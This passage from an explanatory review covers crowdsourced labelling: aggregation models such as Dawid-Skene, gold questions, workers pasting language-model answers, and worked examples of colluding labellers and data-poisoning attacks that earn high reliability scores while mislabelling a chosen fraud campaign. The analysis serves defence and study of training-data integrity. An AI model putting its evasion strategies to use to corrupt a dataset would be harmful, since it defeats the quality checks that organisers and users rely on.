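EM does this reversal automatically. A labeller with 10% accuracy has a voting weight of ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, so their answer of 1 counts as strong evidence for 0. Suppose this liar and two labellers with 70% accuracy each all answer 1. The log-odds of 1 are 0.85 + 0.85 − 2.20 = −0.50, a probability of 38%, so 0 is more likely to be correct even though all three answered 1. If the liar had answered 0, the probability of 1 would have been 98%.

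Raykar and Yu call labellers who do worse than chance malicious, but their method, SpEM, removes only spammers, because EM can correct for malicious ones. SpEM starts by assuming that every labeller may be a spammer. It relaxes this assumption for labellers whose answers are informative and drops those for whom the assumption grows stronger. In simulations with 100 items, five good labellers and up to 100 spammers, it identified almost 90% of the spammers. Running ordinary EM and discarding anyone whose sensitivity and specificity added up to between 0.95 and 1.05 identified about 40%.

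On real data, removing spammers with SpEM made the labels hardly more accurate than EM's. Workers judged which of two similar bird species each of 108 photographs showed. SpEM dropped 11 of the 39 workers and got 91% of the labels right, compared with 90% for EM and 76% for majority voting. On Snow and colleagues' pairs of sentences, SpEM and EM both scored 93%, and majority voting scored 92%. The main benefit of SpEM is that the organiser can stop paying people whose answers are useless.

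A liar's labels are useful only if the lying follows a stable pattern, and researchers of this period generally built such a pattern into their definition of an adversary. Whitehill and colleagues call any labeller with negative ability adversarial, whether the cause is malice or a consistent misunderstanding. When they added artificial labellers whose answers tended to be wrong, their GLAD model reversed those answers, while the accuracy of majority voting fell steeply. In *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources*, Yan, Fung and colleagues simulated adversaries that flipped labels at random with a fixed probability of between 10% and 40%, which is uniform noise confined to certain labellers. Their method learned to ask those labellers less often, and they concluded that it was robust to malicious labellers.

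Each of these adversaries has a fixed habit, so every answer helps the organiser to estimate it. If a liar is right 10% of the time, an organiser who knows which of the first 100 answers were right can usually estimate that accuracy to within about six percentage points. Shorter records give less precise estimates. In Raykar and Yu's simulations, EM and SpEM produced labels about as good as those from majority voting when each labeller had marked only a few items.

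The spammer score can't distinguish between the two labellers in the fraud-campaign example, who each mislabelled 30 messages in 1,000. If half the messages are spam, the labeller whose errors fell at random has a sensitivity and specificity of about 97%. The one who labelled the whole campaign as legitimate has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%, which gives the same score of 0.88.

### How many labels are enough?

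In the one-coin model, where sensitivity and specificity both equal p, the spammer score is (2p − 1)². Its average over the labellers, usually written q, determines how quickly the error rate falls as we buy more labels.

Suppose ℓ labellers answer an item and we know each one's accuracy. Write their answers as +1 and −1, multiply each by that labeller's value of 2p − 1, and add up the results. If the truth is +1, a labeller's answer is 2p − 1 on average, so after weighting it contributes (2p − 1)² to the total. Liars contribute a positive amount too, because their weights are negative. The expected total is therefore ℓq, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the actual total has the wrong sign:

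P(wrong label) ≤ exp(−ℓq/2).

This bound falls exponentially with the number of labels. If everyone is right 80% of the time, q is 0.36 and 26 labels are enough to guarantee an error rate below 1%. If half the labellers guess at random instead, q falls to 0.18 and it takes 52 labels to give the same guarantee. But if that half is wrong 80% of the time, q is 0.36 again and 26 labels are enough, even though a majority vote in this crowd would be no better than a coin toss.

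An organiser usually doesn't know the labellers' accuracies, but Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) proved in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that the error can still fall exponentially with ℓq. They assign items to labellers at random, then repeatedly update estimates of the correct labels and of the labellers' reliability. The guarantee requires that labellers be better than chance on average and that their overall quality not be too low for the number of labels collected.

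In their analysis, the number of labels needed per item grows in proportion to 1/q, whereas majority voting can need a number proportional to 1/q². Suppose one labeller in ten is always right and the rest toss coins, so that q is 0.1. For a 1% error rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 92 labels per item if we weight the answers as above, and about 920 if we count them equally.

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011) studied how to rule out the mirror-image solution on websites that rely on visitors' ratings to find abusive posts. They showed that the site needs to identify only one rater who is right more than half the time. Their algorithm can then estimate the posts' quality, with an error that shrinks rapidly towards zero as ratings accumulate. They also examined raters who manipulate their votes, which most work of this period did not.

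These guarantees rest on the assumption that all items are equally hard.

### Antivirus vendors as labellers

Antivirus programs regularly disagree about whether a file is malicious, and the truth may not become clear for months. Researchers who need labelled files often use a fixed rule, such as calling a file malicious if at least four programs flag it. In *Better Malware Ground Truth*, Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015) treated antivirus vendors as labellers of unknown accuracy and applied a Dawid-Skene-type model to about 279,000 files. They tested it against labels derived from later scans, when vendors had had time to correct their mistakes. The model predicted these labels more accurately than any rule that only counted detections.

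The researchers also gave the method the correct answers for some files. With as few as 100 of these, a weighted combination of the vendors' verdicts detected 80% of malicious files while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. The best counting rule detected 60% at the same false-alarm rate. The labellers in this model are the vendors, not the adversaries who write the malware, and the model assumes that the vendors have stable habits and make errors independently. Independence is doubtful when several products use the same detection engine.

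In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017) compared 17 ways to combine labels on five real datasets and found that none was consistently the best. The Dawid-Skene model still performed well against much newer methods on tasks where workers chose from a fixed set of answers. More detailed models can describe more kinds of error, but they have to estimate more numbers from the same answers. For example, GLAD has to estimate a difficulty for each of Snow and colleagues' 800 sentence pairs from only ten answers per pair.

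## What paid and volunteer labellers have been seen to do, 2010 to 2026

Researchers tested many of these models on simulated labellers, whose habits they chose themselves. Studies of real people suggest three motives for giving bad answers: to finish quickly, to earn money from a third party who wants a particular result, or to damage the system that uses the answers. People saving effort tend to make errors on any question that takes work, whereas people with a stake in the result make them on particular items. Researchers usually see only the answers, so they have to infer the motive.

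### Saving effort

Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, paid 1,000 people 20 cents each to complete a 34-question survey on CrowdFlower, a website similar to Mechanical Turk. Seven questions required written answers, mostly about tasks the workers had recently done, and two easy questions checked whether they were paying attention. The researchers left out some of CrowdFlower's usual quality controls to see how people behaved without them.

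Of the 1,000 workers, 432 failed at least one of the two attention checks. Only 335 of the 568 who passed both answered everything properly. Five experts read the other 665 workers' answers and sorted these workers into types, with some fitting two.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rule breaker | Gives fewer than the five keywords requested | About 65% of the 233 who passed the checks |
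| Fast deceiver | Types gibberish, or pastes the survey's title into several answers | Nearly 60% of the 432 who failed a check |
| Smart deceiver | Gives "one, two, three" as keywords, which fits the required format | About 13% of all 665 |
| "Gold standard prey" | Answers well but fails a check | Just over 6% of all 665 |
| Ineligible worker | Says "this is my first task" in a survey for experienced workers | About 2.5% of all 665 |

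At least 47 of the 233 imperfect workers who passed the checks (over 20%) were "smart deceivers", who gave irrelevant answers. About 40 people whose other answers were good failed the checks.

Gadiraju and colleagues describe most of this behaviour as malicious, but they acknowledge that they can't infer a worker's intentions from answers alone. Their observations fit well with workers trying to save effort. Fast deceivers finished soonest, and workers who failed the checks did worse on questions that needed more writing. The survey asked three questions about one recent task and then the same three about another. Among imperfect workers who passed the checks and began with an acceptable answer, nearly 60% gave their first bad answer at the fourth question, when the repetition started. Boredom could also explain some of this. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone wanted the survey to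 produce a particular result.

### What gold questions measure

Because workers can start well and then lose interest, organisers often keep testing them throughout a job. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings on Figure Eight, formerly CrowdFlower. After an initial quiz, workers see pages of ten questions, with one gold question on each page. Workers count as trusted if they have answered at least four gold questions and got at least 70% of them right. In the setting the researchers analyse, each worker sees at most 19 gold questions.

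Gold questions are a reasonable way to catch people who answer without reading. If each question has two possible answers, someone who tosses a coin has a 31% chance of getting at least three out of four right, but only a 3% chance of at least 14 out of 19. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), point out that gold questions can also measure a worker's quality even when the majority is wrong.

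A gold score measures a worker's average accuracy on the gold questions. Gold questions need clear, objective answers, so the score probably overstates how well a worker does on ambiguous items. It is also a poor measure of accuracy on a small group of items, such as one fraud campaign, because few gold questions are likely to come from that group. With a pass mark of 70%, a worker can get three in ten gold questions wrong and keep working.

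The score is even less informative if workers know which questions are gold, and Checco and colleagues showed that workers who cooperate can identify them. They estimated the effect with simulations based on records of two jobs in which people had classified sentences from political texts. One job had 29,594 answers from 336 workers and the other had 76,183 answers from 230 workers. In the simulations, every worker cooperated and put effort only into the questions that seemed to be gold.

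In the larger job, workers could stay above the 70% pass mark while answering only half the questions. In the smaller job, answering a fifth was enough when there were few gold questions or few answers per item. The organiser would have seen acceptable scores even though most of the other labels were worthless. This is a worst case, because the researchers reasoned that workers would save hardly any time if only 10% of them cooperated.

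Real workers behaved much better than the simulated ones. The researchers asked 244 people to decide whether reviews of clothes and shoes mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit or neither. One group received no help identifying the gold questions, one could see exactly which they were, and one received unreliable hints. Workers who could see which questions were gold spent more time on them but didn't neglect the rest. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for the group without help. Unreliable hints made no measurable difference.

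The researchers suggest that workers may do better when less anxious about hidden tests. But the researchers supplied the hints and told the workers about them, so the trial doesn't show what workers would do if they had organised the scheme themselves to save time.

The most obvious remedy is to use more gold questions, but experts have to write the answers and the organiser has to pay workers for labels it already has. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job. Collecting more answers per item helped little, and changing how the website selected gold questions made almost no difference. The researchers are more hopeful about generating new gold questions automatically and about keeping the same workers for longer, which could also improve the work. Organisers could also look for workers who spend much less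 time on ordinary questions than on gold ones, although this might penalise honest people who work quickly.

### Answers written by language models

A worker can now save effort by asking a language model for the answers. In a survey for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), 34% of participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. Others may have done so without admitting it.

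*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) identified typical features of answers written with a language model and looked for them in a series of surveys with 250 participants. The share of such answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These percentages are rough because the surveys were small and the researchers inferred model use from the answers. Keystroke records give more direct evidence, because someone who pastes an answer types very little. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025.

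All this evidence concerns written answers. A labeller who clicks "spam" or "legitimate" leaves no text to analyse, so the share of these labels that come from language models could be higher or lower than it is for written answers.

Some survey respondents may not be people. In 2014, Lasecki and colleagues considered automated workers fairly easy to detect because most paid tasks required human understanding. Language models have greatly weakened that defence. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) discusses the threat to recruitment websites, which appeal to researchers by promising "100% human" responses. Fully automated respondents are hard to count because an organiser may not be able to tell whether a person read the question before a model answered it.

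The main danger for a labelling project is that labellers who use the same model share its mistakes. The study that reported the 34% figure found that answers generated by language models were more alike than answers people had written before ChatGPT existed.

Suppose 11 labellers answer each item and each is right 80% of the time. If they make errors independently, their majority is wrong on 1.2% of items. If four of them instead copy their answers from the same language model, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong on 8.5% of items. Each mistake by the model produces four wrong votes, so only two of the other seven labellers need to be wrong for the majority to be wrong.

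If more than 37.5% of labellers copy the model, fewer than half of the labels on an item it gets wrong will be right on average, so hiring more people in the same proportions no longer solves the problem. The Dawid-Skene model may do even worse than a majority vote, because it rates the copiers as accurate. The copiers would also probably pass a gold test with a pass mark of 70%.

### Money from a third party

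Copying from a model causes shared errors that nobody intended. A third party could also pay several labellers to make the same error on purpose.

Lasecki and colleagues tested whether workers would act against one employer for money from another. In experiments with 1,140 people on Mechanical Turk, they used one task to recruit workers to attack a second task, and a significant portion were willing to take part. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015), the same researchers found that about a third of workers were willing to pass on potentially sensitive information from the other task, and that higher pay doubled that number. But workers who leak information might refuse to mislabel data, and vice versa.

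In *Man vs. Machine* (2014), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied two Chinese websites where customers openly hired people to run campaigns on Weibo, a microblogging service. Most campaigns involved reposting messages or following a customer's account. The workers did not label training data, so the study offers only indirect evidence about labellers.

The websites published records of who had done which job. The researchers used three years of these records, covering more than a million tasks, to identify 28,947 worker accounts that were still active. They trained detectors to tell these accounts from ordinary ones using 35 features, such as how often an account's messages received comments and how many messages it posted in quick succession. The best detector classified 95% of accounts correctly, and 99% when it only had to recognise workers who had completed more than 100 tasks.

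The workers' profiles looked fairly normal, and more than three quarters of their accounts had been active for at least a year. Workers were more likely than ordinary users to use software that posted harmless messages from a shared collection. The researchers inferred that these messages served as cover for the paid ones. Strategic labellers' correct answers would similarly help hide their deliberate mistakes.

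To simulate workers who changed their behaviour to avoid detection, Wang and colleagues then altered the workers' account data to resemble that of ordinary users. If workers knew exactly how a detector worked, 20% to 50% of them could escape by changing one well-chosen feature, and 99% by changing five. If they knew only what ordinary accounts looked like, they had to change 15 features for 98% of them to escape, even against the detector that was easiest to fool this way.

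The website operators could also corrupt the detectors' training labels by adding innocent accounts to the published records. In a simulation with almost as many added innocent accounts as real workers, the false-alarm rates of two detectors rose by more than ten percentage points. Operators who did this would be strategic labellers, but the researchers did not observe any doing so.

### How much sabotage has anyone documented?

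The clearest evidence of people mislabelling items to mislead a classifier comes from email, where, for example, spammers have used other people's webmail accounts to vote "not spam". Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common poisoning attack he and his colleagues observed was an attempt to shift a classifier's boundary by polluting its training data. Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, which makes the whole filter harder to evade.

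These attackers took part as users rather than hired labellers. Spammers also make money from the damage, so their motive isn't purely sabotage. A stolen account may have a good record, but only because its real owner voted honestly. Websites where anonymous visitors vote on chatbots' answers are open to similar abuse.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a paid labeller in a working project who kept a good record and deliberately mislabelled the items that mattered. Studies of such attacks usually simulate them. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023) calculates what malicious workers could do to four existing datasets. It cites the study of Weibo campaigns, among others, to support its assumption that such workers can choose which items to label.

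The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that strategic labellers are rare. An organiser without the correct labels would struggle to notice one, and a company that did notice might prefer not to publish it. If a project has a 20% chance of having a strategic labeller, and the organiser would have a 5% chance of detecting and reporting one, the absence of a report lowers the 20% only to 19%. If the chance of detecting and reporting one were 80%, the absence of a report would lower it to 5%.

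The lack of cases also does not suggest that strategic labellers are common but well hidden, since we would expect no reports if nobody had tried, and many labelling jobs offer an outsider little to gain. Researchers could get better evidence by adapting Lasecki and colleagues' experiment. In a test project of their own, they could offer workers money to mislabel a few chosen items, then count how many accept and how many of those the usual checks catch.

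## A labeller who is right almost everywhere and wrong where it matters, 2014 to 2023

Researchers can calculate what a strategic labeller could do without a documented case. In 2014, Miller and colleagues presented active learning in the presence of an adversary as an open problem. Spammers and other attackers keep changing their material to get past classifiers, so security companies constantly need new labels and have to choose carefully where to direct human effort. The researchers warned that active learning can worsen a classifier's existing weaknesses, and proposed a software testbed for experiments.

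Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, describe and criticise an attack from that earlier paper. (The two Millers are different people.) In each round of labelling, the attacker adds an unlabelled item near the classifier's boundary, where the learner is sure to pick it. They object that this attacker knows the exact classifier after every round and the true distribution of items and labels, which nobody knows in practice. The attack also appears to rely on the labeller mislabelling the added items, which they doubt would happen often. But an attacker who also controls some of the labellers can have them mislabel those items.

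### Two colluders and three honest labellers

In the earlier example, 30 of the 1,000 messages belong to a single fraud campaign. If three honest labellers each have an 80% chance of labelling any given message correctly, independently of one another, their majority is wrong on 104 messages on average, about three of them in the campaign.

The organiser then hires two more labellers, who secretly work for the fraudster. They mark all 30 campaign messages as legitimate and label the other 970 messages correctly. Each is therefore 97% accurate, far better than the honest labellers.

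If all five votes count equally, the colluders win on a campaign message whenever at least one honest labeller makes a mistake. This happens with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, so about half the campaign gets through. If the organiser weights the votes by accuracy, each honest labeller gets a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and each colluder gets ln(0.97/0.03), or 3.48. The colluders' combined weight of 6.95 exceeds the honest labellers' 4.16 even when all three honest labellers agree, so the whole campaign gets through.

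| Method | Expected errors in the 30 campaign messages | Expected errors in the other 970 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest labellers, majority vote | 3.1 | 100.9 | 104.0 |
| All five labellers, equal votes | 14.6 | 7.8 | 22.4 |
| All five labellers, votes weighted by accuracy | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |

The colluders cut the overall error rate from 10.4% to 3%, so an organiser who measured only that rate would probably want to hire them again.

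Hiring more honest labellers helps, but it takes many of them. With the same weights, the colluders still win on 32% of the campaign against 10 honest labellers and on about 3% against 20.

### Why the reliability scores are misleading

Weighting votes by accuracy gives more errors here than equal voting, because the colluders break the assumptions behind the weights. If all five labellers had fixed accuracies and made errors independently, this weighting would give the fewest errors possible.

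The Dawid-Skene model assumes that a labeller's error rate is the same for every item in a category. The colluders' 97% accuracy is an average of 0% in the campaign and 100% everywhere else. Estimating separate rates for spam and legitimate mail doesn't solve the problem. If half the messages are spam, each colluder recognises 94% of spam and 100% of legitimate mail. A colluder is then about 17 times (1/0.06) as likely to answer "legitimate" when a message is legitimate as when it is spam. That gives each colluder a weight of 2.81 on the campaign messages, and their combined weight of 5.63 still exceeds 4.16. Adding item difficulty, as GLAD does, doesn't help either, because it multiplies every labeller's weight on a message by the same number.

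The model also adds the colluders' weights together as though they had answered independently. Since they planned their answers together, the second answer adds no information. If the organiser knew this and counted the pair as one labeller with a weight of 3.48, the three honest labellers would outvote them whenever all three were right, and 48.8% of the campaign would get through instead of all of it.

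Finally, the model treats a labeller's record as a guide to their next answer. We can learn almost nothing from the colluders' 970 correct answers about how they will label the next fraudulent invoice, because they chose where to be correct. A longer record on ordinary mail would only give a more precise estimate of their accuracy there, which doesn't apply to the campaign.

So far we have assumed that the organiser knows everyone's true accuracy. If the organiser must estimate it with EM, the colluders' scores rise further. Suppose EM starts from the majority vote of all five labellers. The colluders match that vote on 97.7% of messages, slightly more than their true accuracy, because EM counts their lies as correct on the campaign messages where they won the vote. In the next round, their votes carry enough weight to decide every label, and their estimated accuracy rises to 99.9%, then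 approaches 100%. The honest labellers end up at 78.2%, since EM now counts their correct answers in the campaign as mistakes.

The answers do contain a warning sign. If the colluders were perfect and the honest labellers were right 78.2% of the time, the three honest labellers would all contradict the colluders on about ten of the 1,000 messages. They do so on about 23, of which 15 are in the campaign. An organiser who checked how well the model fitted would notice this, but couldn't tell from the answers alone who was at fault. The same pattern would appear if the two accurate labellers were honest and the other three had all misunderstood the campaign.

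Gold questions are unlikely to expose the colluders. If the organiser picks 20 at random from the 1,000 messages, there is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that none comes from the campaign. A colluder loses only one mark for each campaign message that does appear. With a pass mark of 70%, a colluder would have to get at least seven wrong to fail, which has about a one in a million chance of happening. An honest labeller with 80% accuracy fails the same test about 9% of the time.

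The organiser would need 99 gold questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one campaign message. A labeller who got one of the 99 wrong would still have an excellent score.

### Attacking the Dawid-Skene model

The labels in this example came from simple assumptions about honest people. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, instead added simulated malicious workers to labels that real people had supplied. The organiser combined all the labels with the Dawid-Skene model, and the attacker chose the malicious workers' answers to make the following total as large as possible:

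(number of final labels that change) + λ × (sum of α + β over the malicious workers).

Here α and β are the sensitivity and specificity that the model estimates for each malicious worker, and λ sets the importance of looking reliable compared with changing labels. The researchers set λ to 1. Since α and β can't exceed 1, a perfect reputation for one worker counts only as much as two changed labels. A good reputation helps mainly because the model gives the worker's votes more weight. The malicious workers therefore agree with the honest ones on items where they are unlikely to change the result, and use the extra weight on items where the result is closer.

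The attacker knows which aggregation method the organiser uses and has seen every honest label. Miao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the labels by intercepting communications between the workers and the organiser, but they assume this knowledge mainly to study the worst case. In other respects the attacker is weaker than our colluders, because the malicious workers can't choose which items they label, and each receives a random set about as large as an honest worker's.

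The results depended heavily on the dataset. One dataset had 2,134 images of smiles, with about eight honest labels per image. When 27% of the workers were malicious, they changed nearly half of the final labels. Another had 1,000 tweets about companies, which workers had marked as positive or not, with 20 honest labels per tweet. With the same share of malicious workers, at most about 2% of the final labels changed.

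The larger number of honest labels probably explains some of this difference, but not all of it. In a third dataset, workers had judged whether two descriptions referred to the same product. Each pair had only three honest labels, yet the attack changed fewer than 30% of the results. Whitehill and colleagues' experiment showed that people find it hard to tell whether a smile is genuine, so the honest votes on many of the smiles were probably already close.

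In the smiles dataset, two malicious workers changed more than 10% of the final labels, or over 213 images. Each worker labelled 250 images, slightly fewer than the average honest worker, and their 500 malicious labels made up 2.7% of all the labels in the dataset.

These figures count every changed label, whether or not the original was correct. The honest workers had made many mistakes about smiles, and some of the changes may have corrected those mistakes. Changing half the labels therefore doesn't necessarily produce an error rate of 50%.

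Miao and colleagues compared their attack with two simpler ones. Workers who always contradicted the honest result received very low reliability scores, workers who answered at random scored around 50%, and neither group had much influence. Workers who followed the strategic plan had high scores compared with the honest workers in all three datasets. This confirms on real data that the Dawid-Skene model can limit the influence of workers who always lie and still rate strategic liars as reliable.

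The researchers also limited the attacker to knowing the honest labels for only part of the dataset, down to 30% of the items. The malicious workers then labelled only those items. They still scored well for reliability and did more damage than the simpler attacks, but their advantage shrank as the attacker knew less.

### Choosing items without knowing the method

On many websites, workers choose their own tasks. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* therefore lets malicious workers choose which items to label, up to a fixed total. It also assumes that they don't know how the organiser will combine the labels, so they plan the attack against a method they know and hope it works against the organiser's.

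This attacker also has two aims, changing final labels and looking reliable. Looking reliable now means agreeing with the results honest workers would have produced on their own, so the malicious workers don't need to know how the organiser scores reliability. The researchers measured success by the share of correct final labels that became wrong, which is more informative than counting every change.

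In their largest experiment, they added five malicious workers to each of four datasets, each of whom labelled half the items. They planned attacks against four methods: majority voting, weighted majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model and ZenCrowd, a version of the one-coin model. They then tested each attack against eight methods. The table shows the average results for the attacks planned against the Dawid-Skene model and ZenCrowd, and the malicious workers' share of all labels.

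| Task | Honest labels per item | Malicious share of workers | Malicious share of labels | Correct results overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Opinions of companies | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Matching products | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The malicious workers were a small minority of the people in every dataset, but they supplied a substantial share of the labels. In the product-matching task, five of the 181 workers supplied nearly half of all the labels, which helps explain how they overturned more than half of the correct results. An organiser could prevent this version of the attack by limiting the number of items per account.

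Attacks planned against the Dawid-Skene model also worked against majority voting, where they overturned between 9% and 47% of correct results. But on three of the four datasets, attacks planned against majority voting overturned at most 0.4% of the Dawid-Skene model's correct results. Attackers have no reputation to protect under majority voting, so an attack planned against it can consist entirely of lies, which the Dawid-Skene model detects. An attacker who doesn't know which method the organiser uses therefore does better to assume that it scores reliability.

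A few attacks overturned about 99% of a method's correct results. The malicious workers probably did this by pushing the method into the mirror-image solution, which reverses every label, rather than by winning the vote on almost every item.

The researchers also gave the workers ten gold questions, this time with two malicious workers in each dataset. The malicious workers averaged 87% on the opinions of companies and 91% on the products, compared with 80% and 79% for honest workers. On the other two tasks, they averaged 75% and 74%, compared with 84% for honest workers on both. They did better than honest workers on only two of the four tasks, although the paper describes them as looking more able on average. Even someone who is right 74% of the time has about a 75% chance of getting at least seven of the ten gold questions right.

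The attack was much weaker when the malicious workers could see the honest labels for only 30% of the items, and they overturned between 0.2% and 1.8% of correct results. These workers also supplied fewer labels than in the larger experiment, and there was only one of them in the product-matching task, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their limited knowledge.

Both studies treat every overturned label as equally valuable to the attacker, so the malicious workers can concentrate on whichever labels are easiest to change. But a fraudster needs particular messages to get through, and gains nothing from changing the label of a borderline newsletter. The results therefore show how many labels a small group can change, but not how hard it would be to change a specific set.

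### Reputations that change over time

In these attacks, the organiser collects all the labels before estimating anyone's reliability. An active learner chooses its next query as the answers arrive, so it needs a current estimate of each labeller's reliability. *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (2021) updates a confidence score for each labeller and reports that this makes malicious mislabelling much less effective.

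Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019), in *Adversarial Active Learning in the Presence of Weak and Malicious Oracles*, studied crowds in which many labellers lie strategically. Their learner models the labellers and the data together. They report that it did as well as a learner that always received correct labels, even when only a third of the labellers were genuine. It also did better than majority voting and GLAD when every labeller was either weak or malicious.

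That last result can't come from the labellers' agreement alone, because reversing every label would leave that agreement unchanged. The learner must also have used information from the data or from regularities in the lies. Lies with fewer regularities could therefore be harder to resist.

Labellers who know that an organiser is updating their scores can also choose when to lie. Mathematicians have studied this problem with a forecaster who predicts a series of yes-or-no outcomes on the advice of two experts. One expert is honest and right with probability μ, while the other is malicious and always knows the correct answer. The forecaster's prediction is a weighted average of their answers, and the loss is its distance from the truth. After each round, the forecaster learns the correct answer and, if an expert was wrong, multiplies that expert's weight by ε, a number between 0 and 1. This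 is a version of the multiplicative weights algorithm.

In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (2020), Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues first suppose that the malicious expert has to plan every lie in advance. In the long run, no plan does noticeably more harm than lying every time, which gives an average loss of 1 − μ. They conclude that the algorithm isn't very robust, since even a naive liar can do nearly as much harm as the best planner. But the forecaster would suffer the same average loss by listening only to the honest expert. In *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (2020), Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang therefore interpret the same result as showing that the malicious expert causes no extra loss. Their interpretation seems better, because the forecaster soon learns to ignore someone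 who always lies.

The malicious expert can do more harm by reacting to events. They lose relative weight when they lie and the honest expert is right, and regain it when they tell the truth and the honest expert is wrong. Bayraktar and colleagues analyse a malicious expert who starts with half the weight and lies whenever they hold that share. After losing weight, they tell the truth until they regain it.

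If μ is 80% and ε is 0.5, the malicious expert lies in 20% of rounds, so their record is as good as the honest expert's. However, the forecaster's average loss rises from 20% to 22.7%, because the lies come when the malicious expert has the most influence. A harsher penalty, with ε at 0.1, raises the average loss to 26.5%, because the forecaster almost ignores the malicious expert in the rounds when that expert tells the truth. Other strategies may do more harm, but Bayraktar and colleagues prove that none can raise the long-run loss above 1 − μ², which is 36% in this example.

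They also show that the forecaster can bring the long-run loss back to 1 − μ by reducing the penalty for a mistake as the rounds go by. Over 10,000 rounds, their bound guarantees an average loss within about 1.2 percentage points of the honest expert's.

An organiser who collects labels can't rely on this guarantee, because it requires knowing the correct answer after every round. Without correct answers, lying doesn't lower a labeller's score as long as the final labels match the lies. In our example with five labellers, the colluders' lies even improved their scores.

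The guarantee also concerns the average loss, which can be low even if the whole campaign gets through. Suppose the malicious expert labels 500 messages correctly before the campaign begins, while the honest expert makes 100 mistakes. With ε at 0.5, each mistake halves an expert's weight, so the honest expert's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the malicious expert's. The malicious expert then lies about all 30 campaign messages, and the honest expert gets about six of them wrong. This narrows the gap by only about 24 halvings, so the forecaster follows the malicious expert throughout the campaign. If the malicious expert labels the remaining messages correctly, the forecaster's average loss over all 1,000 messages is only about 3%, far below the 20% that the guarantee allows. Shrinking the penalties over time doesn't prevent this.

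### Honest labellers and misleading items

An attacker can also produce targeted errors without controlling any labellers. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) added images containing a special pattern to the data from which an active learner chose images for people to label. They designed the pattern so that the learner would select these images and honest people would label them wrongly. After training on those labels, the classifier put other images with the pattern in the attacker's chosen category, but classified images without it as before. They tested the attack with human labellers on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial machine learning service.

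The effect on the classifier resembles that of our two colluders, but the organiser can't prevent it by removing dishonest labellers. If the image fools most people, asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely. The people it fooled would get higher reliability scores, because they agree with the majority.

This attack depends on the labellers giving a definite answer. *Adversarial Learning* points out that people who can't classify an item with confidence may reject it, which would keep it out of the training data. That wouldn't help if the image made them confident in the wrong answer.

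The two kinds of attack need different models because the error depends on the labeller when a labeller lies, but mainly on the image when an image is misleading. The organiser therefore has to look for suspicious images as well as suspicious labellers.

### What a model of an adversary has to specify

"Robust to malicious labellers" can mean different things, because a method that handles one adversary may fail against another with more accounts or better information. The table compares the assumptions in the studies of labelling and malicious experts.

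| Assumption | Miao and colleagues | *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* | Bayraktar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Change many final labels and look reliable | Change many final labels and look reliable | Cause the greatest total loss |
| Knowledge | The aggregation method, and honest labels for all or some items | Honest labels for all or some items, but not the method | The correct answers, the honest expert's accuracy, the algorithm and the history |
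| Accounts and labels | Between 3% and 27% of workers, usually with as many labels each as an average honest worker | Up to five workers, each labelling up to half the items | One of two experts, who answers in every round |
| Free choice of items? | No | Yes | No |
| Timing | The organiser combines all the labels at once | The organiser combines all the labels at once | The forecaster updates the weights after each round |
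| Measure of harm | Share of final labels that change | Share of correct final labels that become wrong | Average loss per round |

It is essential to limit how many accounts the adversary controls. If malicious accounts outnumber honest ones, they can copy the honest labellers' pattern of agreement with every label reversed, and no method could identify the truth from the answers alone. The number of labels from each account also needs a limit, as the product-matching example showed.

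An organiser who sets a strict pass mark forces an attacker to give many more correct labels for each false one. A labeller who wants to slip in 30 false labels needs 970 correct ones to keep an accuracy of 97%, but only 70 to keep an accuracy of 70%. The extra correct labels improve the rest of the dataset, but don't protect the campaign from the false ones.

Free choice of items helps attackers because without it they may never see the messages they want to mislabel. If the organiser assigned each of our two colluders a random 100 of the 1,000 messages, each would receive only about three from the campaign. On average, they would have only about 0.3 campaign messages in common, so they could seldom vote together. The attacker would need many more accounts to cover the whole campaign.

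None of the three measures of harm in the table would show that the errors were concentrated in a single campaign. In our example, adding the colluders and weighting by accuracy reduced the average error rate from 10.4% to 3%, but raised the error rate in the campaign from 10.4% to 100%. An organiser who cares about fraud needs to measure the worst result for any group of messages, as well as the average over all messages.

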